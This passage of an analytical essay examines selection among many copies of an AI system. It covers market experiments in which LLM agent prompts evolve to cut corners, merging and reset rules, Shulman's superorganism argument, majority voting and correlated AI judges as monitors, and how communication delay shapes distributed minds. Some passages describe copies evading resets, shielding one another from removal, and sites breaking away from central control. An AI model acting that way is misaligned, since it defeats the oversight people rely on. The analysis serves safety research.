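A ban on copying wouldn't prevent selection entirely, because instances can also differ in how long they last. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. Suppose a system starts no new instances, and in each cycle shuts down 5% of its ordinary instances but only 1% of those that look busy. If 1% look busy at first, 38% of the survivors will look busy after 100 cycles. Giving every instance a short, fixed lifetime would prevent this, because looking busy would no longer help an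 instance last.

### Who decides what gets copied

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, measured how much the copying rule matters. In each run, 20 agents solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral version without money, two randomly chosen agents were replaced by copies of others each round.

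The table shows averages over ten runs of each kind.

| Rule | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The token market neither rewarded accuracy nor penalised errors, but accuracy collapsed because the model has to write out its working to get these problems right. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Nobody had told the agents how the market worked, and they had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't have planned to cut corners. Perfectly loyal copies would have evolved in the same way. The rise in accuracy under random replacement was not statistically significant, but it suggests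 that the rewording may favour more careful prompts. If so, selection in the token market was strong enough to overcome that tendency.

Control over copying is also central to the debate about "evolvable AI". *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" settings, which people control, from open "ecosystem" settings. A many-copies system in which a central authority approves every new instance is like a breeder. But a site on Mars might have to wait up to 44 minutes for each approval, so it would probably need standing permission to start instances itself, which would move the system towards an ecosystem.

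The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that an article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstated how close the danger was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders mostly test behaviour and so can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A template that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million copies that each faced one such test a day would fail about 300 times a day in total.

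### Competition within and between systems

The Price equation, which the previous section applied to training, also has a form for populations divided into groups. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains how to separate selection between groups from selection within them. If each group is a whole AI system made of many instances, the change in a trait over one cycle is

Δ*Z* = Cov(*W*ⱼ, *Z*ⱼ) + E[Cov(*w*ⱼₖ, *z*ⱼₖ)] + E(*w*ⱼₖ Δ*z*ⱼₖ).

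- *z*ⱼₖ is the trait of instance *k* in system *j*. It can be a measured strength, or simply 1 if the instance has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. *Z* is the average over all instances in all systems.
- *w*ⱼₖ is the instance's relative fitness, meaning its descendants' share of the next cycle's population divided by its own share now. It averages 1.
- *W*ⱼ and *Z*ⱼ are the average fitness and average trait within system *j*.
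- Cov(*W*ⱼ, *Z*ⱼ) is the covariance across systems. It is positive if systems with more of the trait grow faster than their rivals.
- E[Cov(*w*ⱼₖ, *z*ⱼₖ)] is the covariance among the instances of one system, averaged over all systems. It is positive if instances with the trait get more copies than their neighbours.
- E(*w*ⱼₖ Δ*z*ⱼₖ) is the average difference between instances and their descendants, weighted by fitness. It covers learning, retraining and copying errors.

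Suppose systems A and B have 1,000 instances each, and 60% of A's instances have a trait that only 20% of B's have. Within each system, instances with the trait get 5% more copies than the others. But the trait wastes resources, so A, where it is more common, shrinks to 950 instances while B grows to 1,050. Descendants are like their parents, so the last term is zero. Competition between the systems lowers the trait's overall share by 1 percentage point, and selection within them raises it by 0.97 points. The overall share stays almost at 40%, even though the trait becomes more common within both systems.

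A singleton has no rivals, so the term for competition between systems is zero. Even if a trait badly harms the singleton, no better system grows at its expense. The singleton could imitate this competition by giving more hardware to whichever site did best as a whole. The equation extends to any number of levels, so sites could form a level between instances and the system.

*Beyond formal equivalence* points out that the terms do not by themselves show the level at which selection acts. For example, if a trait simply helps each instance win hardware on an open market, systems with many instances that have the trait will grow faster, even though selection has not acted on the systems as wholes.

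### Resetting and merging every ten cycles

Now take a single many-copies system in which 1% of instances have a trait that gets them 5% more copies per cycle. If copies inherit the trait and nothing else interferes, the ratio of instances with the trait to those without it after *n* cycles is

(0.01/0.99) × 1.05ⁿ.

After 100 cycles the ratio is 1.33, which means that 57% of instances have the trait.

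Resets stop this growth. If the system returns all instances to the original mix every 10 cycles, the trait's share rises from 1% to 1.6% and then drops back to 1%. The result is the same after 100 cycles or 10,000. However, resets can't push the share below 1%, because the original mix already has the trait at that level.

Merging can instead let the trait keep spreading. Suppose that every 10 cycles the system trains a shared model on records from all its instances and restarts them from that model. If the merge is faithful, 1.6% of the new instances show the trait, the same share as before the merge, and the next 10 cycles start from there. After 100 cycles the share is 57%, exactly as it would be without merging. The shared model now carries the trait, even though the instances may look alike after every merge.

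The merging rule therefore acts as a filter. Let *m* be the factor by which each merge changes the trait's ratio. Over *k* cycles of copying and one merge, the ratio changes by a factor of

*m* × 1.05ᵏ.

The trait becomes rarer only if this is below 1. That requires *m* to be below 0.61 with a merge every 10 cycles and below 0.09 with a merge every 50, so a system that merges less often needs a much stricter filter.

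| Effect of each merge on the trait | *m* | Share after 100 cycles and 10 merges |
|---|---|---|
| Halves its ratio | 0.5 | 0.13% |
| Passes it on faithfully | 1 | 57% |
| Gives its carriers' records extra weight | 1.5 | 98.7% |

The case in the last row could easily happen by accident. A system rewards the same advantage twice if it copies the instances that score best and then gives their records extra weight in the merge.

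A rule that keeps only the changes shared by most instances would remove the trait if applied after 10 cycles, when 1.6% of instances have it. The same rule would give the trait to every instance if applied after 100 cycles without a merge. It would also discard a valuable discovery made by only one instance, so keeping rare discoveries requires judging changes by their merits.

Selecting well among copies depends on having the right measure of merit. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare three ways a population can adapt: selection among fixed behaviours, selection plus inherited learning, and a process in which agents also create variants of themselves and keep the best. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Inherited learning removes that delay, and testing more variants speeds up adaptation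 further. But if agents judge variants by the wrong target, testing more of them only brings the population to that target sooner.

In one version of the model, one action succeeds 70% of the time and a second succeeds the remaining 30%. A lineage grows fastest if 70% of its members choose the first action. An evaluator that wrongly aims for an even split would make the lineage grow about 8% less per generation than it could. Selection on real results can correct such an error, though perhaps slowly. But it requires lineages that behave differently, and a system that keeps merging all its instances into one model may have no such lineages.

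### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Shulman argued in 2010 that copying could make a group of emulations (software copies of human minds) more unified. Shulman's "superorganism" is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

To get more work done, an employer could save an emulation at its most alert and motivated, copy it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than about an hour. An employer could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would accept being deleted, while emulations that cared about their own survival would resist it.

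Deletion also keeps motives stable. Testers could put copies of a saved emulation through staged situations and inspect their software until they were confident of the emulation's loyalties. The superorganism could then run any number of copies that started with those loyalties, replacing each with a fresh one before experience could change its values much.

Shulman gave several reasons why emulations might accept being deleted. Some people think psychological similarity is what matters in survival. On this view, deletion is no worse than forgetting a day if a recent copy lives on. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other emulations might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies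 would want those copies to care about each other, and it could use the same training methods to make sure they did.

Competition would then spread superorganisms. Cheap copying would push wages down towards the cost of running an emulation, so even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage outbid others for hardware. A superorganism could also make money from its training methods without patents, since its members would not copy themselves against the group's interests. In war, it could accept losses that no population of self-concerned individuals would. Shulman imagined a first strike that wins but destroys 90% of the attacker's members, whom a superorganism could replace using captured resources.

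Shulman concluded that superorganisms would tend to dominate unless a singleton controlled the competition, and that they could form a singleton themselves. Rival superorganisms might enforce a treaty through inspection teams made up of copies from each side. The teams would send only short, public messages, and regular resets would stop them from passing secrets to their own side. Such a singleton could protect a liberal democracy or make a totalitarian state permanent.

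The argument relies on two conflicting uses of copying. Fixed templates keep motives stable, but choosing each new template from the best performers is a form of selection, and it can bring in other traits they share. Loyalty tests would filter the templates, but they have the limits that Müller and colleagues describe.

Regular deletion also favours any copy that avoids it. In the example of the 5% advantage, suppose the trait also lets some instances escape each reset. While the trait is rare, it keeps growing from one reset to the next if more than 61% of its carriers escape each reset when resets come every 10 cycles, or more than 9% when they come every 50. These limits are the same as for merging, because a reset that some instances escape acts as an imperfect filter.

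### Hanson's reply and the cost of resets

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that evolution and human history have produced strongly shared values on small scales but much less sharing on large ones. For example, a single brain is more unified than a family, and a firm is more unified than a nation. Shared values also seem less useful than Shulman supposed, since people can coordinate without them and may coordinate badly even when they share them.

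Hanson doubted that a large mind's values are like a small file that every part can keep unchanged. If values are mixed in with everything else the mind knows, parts that adapt to different conditions may also drift apart in their values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Nobody can yet separate the weights that hold a model's goal from its other weights (see the discussion of merging above), which supports this concern.

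He also proposed a less demanding way to get most of the gains, through property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer pay for hardware. Bankrupt agents similarly disappeared in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets. Customers in a real market would check at least some of the answers, so the market need not reward speed alone. But these contracts would select for the ability to earn money, so a system that used them internally would have to make sure that its prices covered everything it cared about.

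Hanson's strongest objection is that resets discard learning. A superorganism that used only brief copies of one central mind would innovate less. If it let copies adapt to different tasks, they might be hard to merge, and the copy that was best on average could be much worse at each task than the copy specialized for it.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose an instance's output starts at 1 and rises by 0.01 in each cycle until the next reset.

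| Cycles between resets | Highest share with the harmful trait | Average output over 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 1.05 |
| 25 | 3.3% | 1.12 |
| 50 | 10.4% | 1.25 |
| No resets | 57% | 1.50 |

Resetting every 10 cycles reduces output by about 30% compared with never resetting, ignoring any harm from the trait. Resets would not reduce output if instances learned nothing lasting. Shulman's method allows some learning, because the owner can save a new snapshot after a copy has mastered the background to a job. But then someone has to check that the copy learned only what it was supposed to.

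### Outvoting a deviant

The copies could watch each other and vote to remove any that had gone wrong, instead of resetting every copy. Computer scientists have studied a hard version of this problem, called Byzantine agreement, in which faulty members may lie and tell different members different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that the non-faulty members can always reach agreement only if fewer than a third of all members are faulty.

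Three copies can't reliably agree if even one of them lies. If B hears "reset the site" from A, but C reports that A said "leave it alone", B can't tell whether A told them different things or C is lying. With four copies, B can compare A's message with reports from two others and go with the majority. Unforgeable signatures remove the requirement that fewer than a third of the copies lie, provided messages arrive within a known time, but the requirement returns if delays are unpredictable. Looser coupling therefore makes the copies harder to police, even when every honest copy works correctly.

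In the running example, the trait reaches a third of the population after about 80 cycles. If its carriers protected each other, the copies without the trait would have to act before then. A system could avoid this deadline by creating new inspectors from the saved original instead of choosing them from the current population.

Agreement doesn't make a decision correct, though. If every copy has the same flaw, a Byzantine protocol works perfectly and all of them agree on the wrong answer. The benefit of asking many judges depends on how independent their errors are. For *N* judges whose errors have correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would do equally well is roughly

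*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of only 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Copies of today's models make highly correlated errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open models estimate unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, so 30 copies were worth only 1.1 independent judges. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%, while unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but left the shared error unchanged. A unanimous verdict from such a team is therefore little better than one copy's opinion, even after a long discussion.

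Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found the same pattern in a task closer to policing. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve such things as programs and mathematical solutions. Repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. In their basic model, if each judge is right with probability *p*, the chance that a majority of infinitely many judges is wrong is

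Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Judges who are right 80% of the time would never be wrong as a group if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.84, the majority would still be wrong 18% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge.

Using different models helps somewhat. Li and Hai found correlations of around 0.6 between open models from different families, which would lower the majority's error to 14%. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimate that 30 different models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. A system that uses outside models as judges also has to trust those models' goals. Giving copies of one model different instructions looks less promising. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning different reasoning strategies to different voters did not reduce shared errors in competition mathematics.

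Identical inspectors could still catch a copy that had changed, because the flaws they share came from the original and don't hide what happened to one copy afterwards. Their similarity may even help, since a copy that disagrees with thousands of near-identical ones on the same evidence has probably changed in some way. But the change might be an improvement, such as learning something true and surprising. That copy could look just like one that had gone wrong, and the others might vote to delete it.

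### Speed, visibility and reversibility

A copying advantage builds up over copying cycles, just as a reward advantage builds up over training updates. How fast a trait takes over therefore depends partly on which of the two is more frequent. Coupling determines how the trait reaches the rest of the system.

| | Single process | Many copies, rarely merged | Many copies, often merged |
|---|---|---|---|
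| Speed | An update affects the whole system at once | The trait spreads from copy to copy | Each merge can pass it to the whole system |
| Visibility | No separate lineages to compare | Lineages can be counted and compared | Each merge mixes the lineages |
| Reversibility | The whole system has to go back | One lineage can be reset | The whole system has to go back if the merge let the trait through |

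Separate copies have the advantage that a monitor can count their lineages. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, the descendants of a single founding prompt made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% under random replacement. A monitor could notice such a takeover without knowing which trait caused it. The largest lineage also grew to 47% in the market that rewarded accuracy, so a growing lineage warrants investigation but doesn't prove harm.

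Separate copies also make mistakes easier to undo if the system catches them before a merge. It can delete the lineage with the unwanted trait and keep what the others have learned. If a merge has already spread the trait, the system has to restore an earlier version of the shared model. Every instance then loses what the model has learned since that version, unless the system can repeat the merge without the bad lineage.

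These advantages depend on news arriving in time. A trait with a 5% advantage takes about 94 copying cycles to grow from 1% to half of a site's population. If a site on Mars ran one cycle per hour, headquarters on Earth would have days to notice the trait and order a reset. At one cycle per second, the trait would reach half the population in about a minute and a half, while the first report could take 22 minutes to reach Earth. Headquarters could limit how many cycles a site may run between contacts, but the site might then be unable to make enough copies in an emergency.

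## Which design fits which distance

How much independence a distant site needs depends on how many steps of thought it can take before a message arrives. Take a system that runs at 100 steps a second, roughly the fastest rate neurons in the cortex sustain. The table gives the one-way delay at five scales, with two rows for the solar system. The last column shows how long a decision takes if it requires the parts to exchange results 100 times.

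| Scale | One-way delay | Delay in steps | Decision that needs 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building | 1 microsecond | 0.0001 | 1 second |
| Earth | 0.1 seconds | 10 | 10 seconds |
| Earth and Moon | 1.3 seconds | 130 | 2 minutes |
| Solar system: Earth and Mars | 3–22 minutes | 18,000–130,000 | 5–37 hours |
| Solar system: Earth and Neptune | 4.2 hours | 1.5 million | 17 days |
| Nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 13 billion | 420 years |

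The first two rows assume fibre (200 metres of it in the building), and the others assume light in a vacuum. In the building, thinking takes up nearly all of the second.

### From one building to the nearest star

Inside a building, the parts can share their full working state at every step if the links have enough bandwidth, so they have nothing to delegate or merge. The same is true of any system up to about 2,000 kilometres across, because a signal in fibre can cover that distance in one step.

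An Earth-sized mind would complete ten steps in the time a message takes to cross it. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* argues that a very large mind cannot "be of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation. That standard seems too strict, because the slowest signals in a human brain also take about ten of its fastest cycles to arrive. An Earth-sized system could share plans and results several times a second, but it would have to delegate anything that needs a response within a fifth of a second, such as blocking an attack on its network. Bandwidth would limit merging, since a delay of a tenth of a second is negligible next to the 70 seconds each merge of Covenant-72B took.

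A base on the Moon could still share its conclusions within seconds, but not its half-finished calculations. It would need local control for landing, docking and anything else that can't wait 2.6 seconds for a reply. It could merge its weights with Earth's about as often as a site on Earth could.

A site on Mars could send observations, proposals and records of its work, and receive statements of purpose that stay valid for days. It would have to make any decision that couldn't wait up to 44 minutes for a reply. Daily merging looks feasible. If the link carried 100 megabits per second, a compressed update like Covenant-72B's, of about 2 gigabytes, would take under three minutes to send, though the uncompressed 300 gigabytes would take nearly seven hours. According to NASA, Voyager 1, the most distant human-made object, was due to reach one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026. That distance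 is fewer than 9 million steps.

Proxima Centauri is 13 billion steps away, so a site there would have to be self-sufficient. It could send home discoveries that are still useful after four years. Merging would hardly work, because the merged model would arrive 8.5 years after the site sent its weights, and the site would have kept learning in the meantime.

Paul Hughes (1997), in the mailing-list thread *goo prophylaxis*, thought a single identity would be very complicated to maintain across a planet, very unlikely across a solar system and impossible between stars, because separate centres would develop different wills while their messages were in transit. The time a nerve pulse takes to cross the brain is much closer to the 40 milliseconds or so that light takes to cross the Earth than to the almost five seconds it takes to cross the Sun, although a reply to Hughes suggested that a star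 was the right comparison.

### Where a single process stops being useful

Beyond 2,000 kilometres, parts that take 100 steps a second can't synchronise at every step, but a slow enough process could span any distance. Parts on Earth and at Proxima Centauri could stay synchronised by taking one step every 4.2 years, but events would settle nearly every question they considered before they reached an answer.

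Parts can also do a batch of work alone before each exchange. If they work for a time *w* and then wait for a delay *d*, they are busy for a share

*w*/(*w* + *d*)

of the time. To stay busy 90% of the time, they must work alone for nine times the delay, so each full cycle takes ten times the delay. That is one second for the Earth, 13 seconds for the Earth and Moon, between 30 minutes and 3.7 hours for Mars, and 42 years for Proxima Centauri.

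If all the parts were on Earth, they would take 90 steps between exchanges. If some were on Mars, they would take between 160,000 and 1.2 million. Either system could count as one process if its parts waited for the exchange before acting. For a system of this speed, waiting probably stops being useful between the Moon and Mars. Few physical jobs on the Moon would suffer from a 13-second wait, but repairs to a leaking habitat on Mars can't be delayed for three hours. The limit would be further out for a system that only planned decades ahead.

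### Designs in between

A central core with short-lived branches keeps all lasting memory and authority in one tightly coupled place. When the core needs something done elsewhere, it starts a branch there with a task, a budget and an expiry date. The branch acts alone, reports back and shuts down, and the core decides what to learn from the report. Internal selection has little effect, because branches keep nothing and can't copy themselves. A stricter version stores a branch's instructions in read-only memory and regularly wipes everything else, but then the branch can't adapt to unforeseen situations.

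A core with short-lived branches suits the Earth and Moon, where a signal's round trip adds at most 2.6 seconds to a job. It can also work on Mars for tasks that last a day or more. Replacing a branch around another star would take the core more than four years, even if the hardware were already there, so branches there could not be short-lived.

Sandberg's *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a tree of regions in which each level synchronises at its own rate. With the cycles above, a building would synchronise at every step, the Earth once a second and Mars every few hours. Each level makes the decisions that can wait for its own cycle and passes summaries upwards. Sandberg suggests that the universe might seem to move at a convenient speed to such a civilisation as a whole, even if it seemed frozen to individual members.

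The top of the tree is too slow to handle emergencies, so it has to prepare for them. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee responds as fast as any individual would. The company used its intelligence earlier, to work out the procedures and incentives that put a capable employee there, which may have taken months. The top of the tree would also have to limit which irreversible commitments the regions could make.

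A federation consists of long-lived units that have their own memory and hardware but follow common rules about property, copying and weapons. They exchange discoveries without merging their weights. This is the only design here that looks workable between stars, though its rules would be hard to change or enforce. Suppose several colonies are each 4.2 light-years from home in different directions. Sending out a proposal, collecting the votes and announcing the result would take at least 12.7 years. If a colony broke the rules, a force sent from home at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive about 47 years later.

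The federation could station enforcers in each colony beforehand. But a reader of *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* asked why governors and garrisons would keep obeying an authority so far away, and the same question applies to these enforcers. Bostrom requires a singleton to have the power to prevent internal threats, which the federation would lack unless the units or their enforcers reliably kept to the rules.

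### Empires and the speed of thought

Millidge argued in 2026 that the solar system is small enough for a single "supermind". The outer planets are only light-hours away, and empires in the age of sail held together despite communication delays of months to a year.

In calendar time, the comparison strongly favours Millidge. A letter from Britain to India took about five months by sail, roughly 900 times as long as a signal takes to reach Neptune. But the same delay feels longer to a mind that thinks faster than a person. The next table shows how many times faster than a person a mind would have to think for each delay to feel like five months.

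| Link | One-way delay | Speed at which it feels like five months |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 130 million times human speed |
| Earth and Moon | 1.3 seconds | 10 million times |
| Earth and Mars at their farthest | 22 minutes | 10,000 times |
| Earth and Neptune | 4.2 hours | 900 times |
| Earth and Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | a tenth of human speed |

The claim therefore looks reasonable for minds up to about a thousand times faster than ours, and doubtful beyond that. Today's models are well within the limit. Pope's rack generates about 50 tokens a second in each conversation, perhaps 15 times as fast as a person speaks.

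*subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* considers much faster minds. At a million times human speed, a message to a distant computer on Earth would seem to take a day or two. The essay compares this to the world before the telegraph, though letters between continents were far slower than that. Mars would seem 6 to 42 years away. At a billion times human speed, a message to the other side of the Earth would seem to take about three years, and the essay concludes that strong singletons and global governments would be unlikely or impossible. Bandwidth would shrink in the same way. Sending a mind of 10¹⁴ bytes across the Atlantic, using all the cables of about 2011, would take roughly ten seconds, which such a mind would experience as 300 years. (The essay says hundreds of thousands of years, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

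One reader of the essay pointed out that trading computers already have this problem. Prices change so fast that a computer can't usefully query another that is more than a few kilometres away.

Other readers objected that a machine need not be impatient. It could wait as long as its goals required, run more slowly, or switch itself off until the reply came. This is a good answer to the idea that fast minds would lose interest in distant places, but a copy that keeps working while it waits will still change.

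Mines, ships and factories change at the same pace however fast anyone thinks, so orders about them don't go out of date any sooner when minds speed up. But a copy's beliefs and aims drift as it thinks and learns, so they drift faster in a faster mind. In the earlier model, a drifting copy on Mars stayed a better judge than headquarters for about three days at the longest signal delay. If it thought and drifted a thousand times faster while conditions on Mars changed at the same rate, it would stay a better judge for only 4.4 minutes, too short for a correction to reach it.

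The empires are also better evidence for a loosely coupled power than for one mind. They coped with delay by letting governors act first and report afterwards, and several of them lost their largest colonies anyway. Millidge grants that even a delay of minutes could rule out real synchrony, and imagines fast thought within regions and slower exchanges between them. So what Millidge calls one mind is close to the tree of regions.

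### What independent minds add

A system might still have reason to keep independent minds even where delay doesn't force it to. Millidge uses the term "internalization gap" for what these minds offer that one mind can't reproduce within itself. If the gap is zero, a single mind loses nothing in the long run by absorbing or replacing all the others.

One reason to expect a small gap is that a more intelligent mind could perhaps copy any strategy a less intelligent one uses, and start specialists inside itself for every task. Millidge lists several ways this could fail. Extra intelligence may use more resources than it gains, and general ability may not cover every specialism. Some strategies also depend on who uses them. For example, nobody would follow the orders of an ordinary person who copied everything a president does.

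Independent minds offer two main benefits, local knowledge and exploration. Millidge expects that faster links and better planning will let a single mind gather most local knowledge. Exploration looks harder for a single mind to reproduce, because a mind that judges all its own ideas can reject the same good ones every time.

Suppose each of ten judges dismisses a good but odd idea 90% of the time. If they judge independently, at least one of them backs it 65% of the time. If they are copies that always agree, they back it only 10% of the time. The copies could also back some rejected ideas at random, but to match the independent judges they would have to back 61% of everything they rejected. Independence also wastes effort on bad ideas. If each judge backs a bad idea 5% of the time, at least one of ten independent judges backs it 40% of the time. Copies that backed 61% of their rejected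 ideas at random would do worse, backing it 63% of the time.

Millidge proposes cleverer remedies, such as using several evaluators with different standards and steering new searches away from paths already tried. AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft, is a somewhat encouraging example because its designers trained a league of competing agents within one central program. A single mind could also avoid exploring the same dead end twice, which scattered explorers often fail to do.

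Millidge tentatively thinks a single mind could explore well enough. Copies of today's models make highly correlated errors, which suggests that this would take deliberate effort. Distance would help, because a site on Mars would have its own experiences and have to make many of its own judgements. Merging the site into the shared model every day would remove much of that variety.

### The same goal after different histories

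Distance might seem irrelevant if every copy could keep exactly the same goal forever. Millidge suggests that with perfect alignment, even regions that could never contact each other again might still count as parts of one mind. Storing a goal file reliably is fairly easy, since a site can keep three copies of the file and take a majority vote on each bit. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a given bit between repairs, the vote will give the wrong bit about three times in a trillion.

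This assumes that designers can keep the goal separate from everything else a copy learns. Even if they can, a copy's actions depend on both its goal and its history. Suppose copies on Earth and near Proxima Centauri both want to build as many safe homes as possible. The distant copy discovers that local dust destroys its pumps, so it stops building homes and starts redesigning the pumps. For the next four years, Earth keeps sending plans for the old pumps. Millidge also expects even perfectly aligned copies to behave differently once their histories differ.

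Because the copies share a goal, they can resolve such a disagreement when the news arrives, but by then they may have made commitments that they can't reverse. Some goals also mean different things in different places. Two copies at different sites, each told to protect "this site", may compete for the same spare parts. A designer can fix that by naming the sites, but unforeseen cases are harder to fix. If copies are told to protect people but not whether software copies of people count, those at distant sites could decide differently long before they could discuss it.

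### Spreading out as insurance

A single disaster can destroy a system that is all in one place. A second data centre in another city protects it against fire and flood. Surviving a large asteroid impact might require a site on the Moon or Mars, and surviving a disaster that affected the whole solar system would require one near another star.

Suppose each site has an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century, with a 1% chance that a disaster such as a faulty update destroys every site. Suppose also that each site away from home has a 1% chance of breaking away from the system for good.

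| Sites, including home | Chance of losing them all | Chance that at least one breaks away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. The first one or two extra sites provide almost all of the protection, while the chance of a breakaway keeps rising with each one added. Copies of one model may also share so many weaknesses that the common risk is much higher than 1%. Distance gives little protection against a malicious message that exploits a shared weakness, because a warning sent afterwards can't overtake it.

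An inactive archive would offer some of the same protection without running a second mind. A stored copy on the Moon can't learn, drift or compete for hardware, but it would need enough hardware to take over and a rule for when to start. If it started after 30 days without contact, a broken link could leave the system with two active cores that both believed they were in charge.

### Staying compact

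A system could also avoid most of these problems by not spreading out. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an expanding "empire-state" with a compact "city-state" that focuses on using local resources more efficiently. The idea also appears in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. Ćirković argues that latency, limited bandwidth and noise make expansion beyond some size inefficient. A compact system could still watch the rest of the galaxy through telescopes and tiny probes.

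Energy need not run out soon. Stars convert less than 1% of their mass into energy by fusion, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much. He also thinks advanced civilisations would lose the biological drives behind expansion, and notes that astronomers have seen no galactic empires. He admits this evidence isn't conclusive, since advanced civilisations may not exist or may not have had time to expand.

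The argument from motives has a more serious weakness, which readers of the essay on subjective time also noticed. Even if most minds preferred to stay home, the few that didn't would end up with most of the space and resources. A singleton could prevent this only by controlling everyone able to leave.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a strong world government may well try to ban interstellar colonies, because independent ones could undo its limits on population, competition and changes in values. The ban would have to work every time, since a single colony that kept expanding could defeat it. It would also leave the civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had expanded, though Hanson expects such a meeting to be roughly a billion years away.
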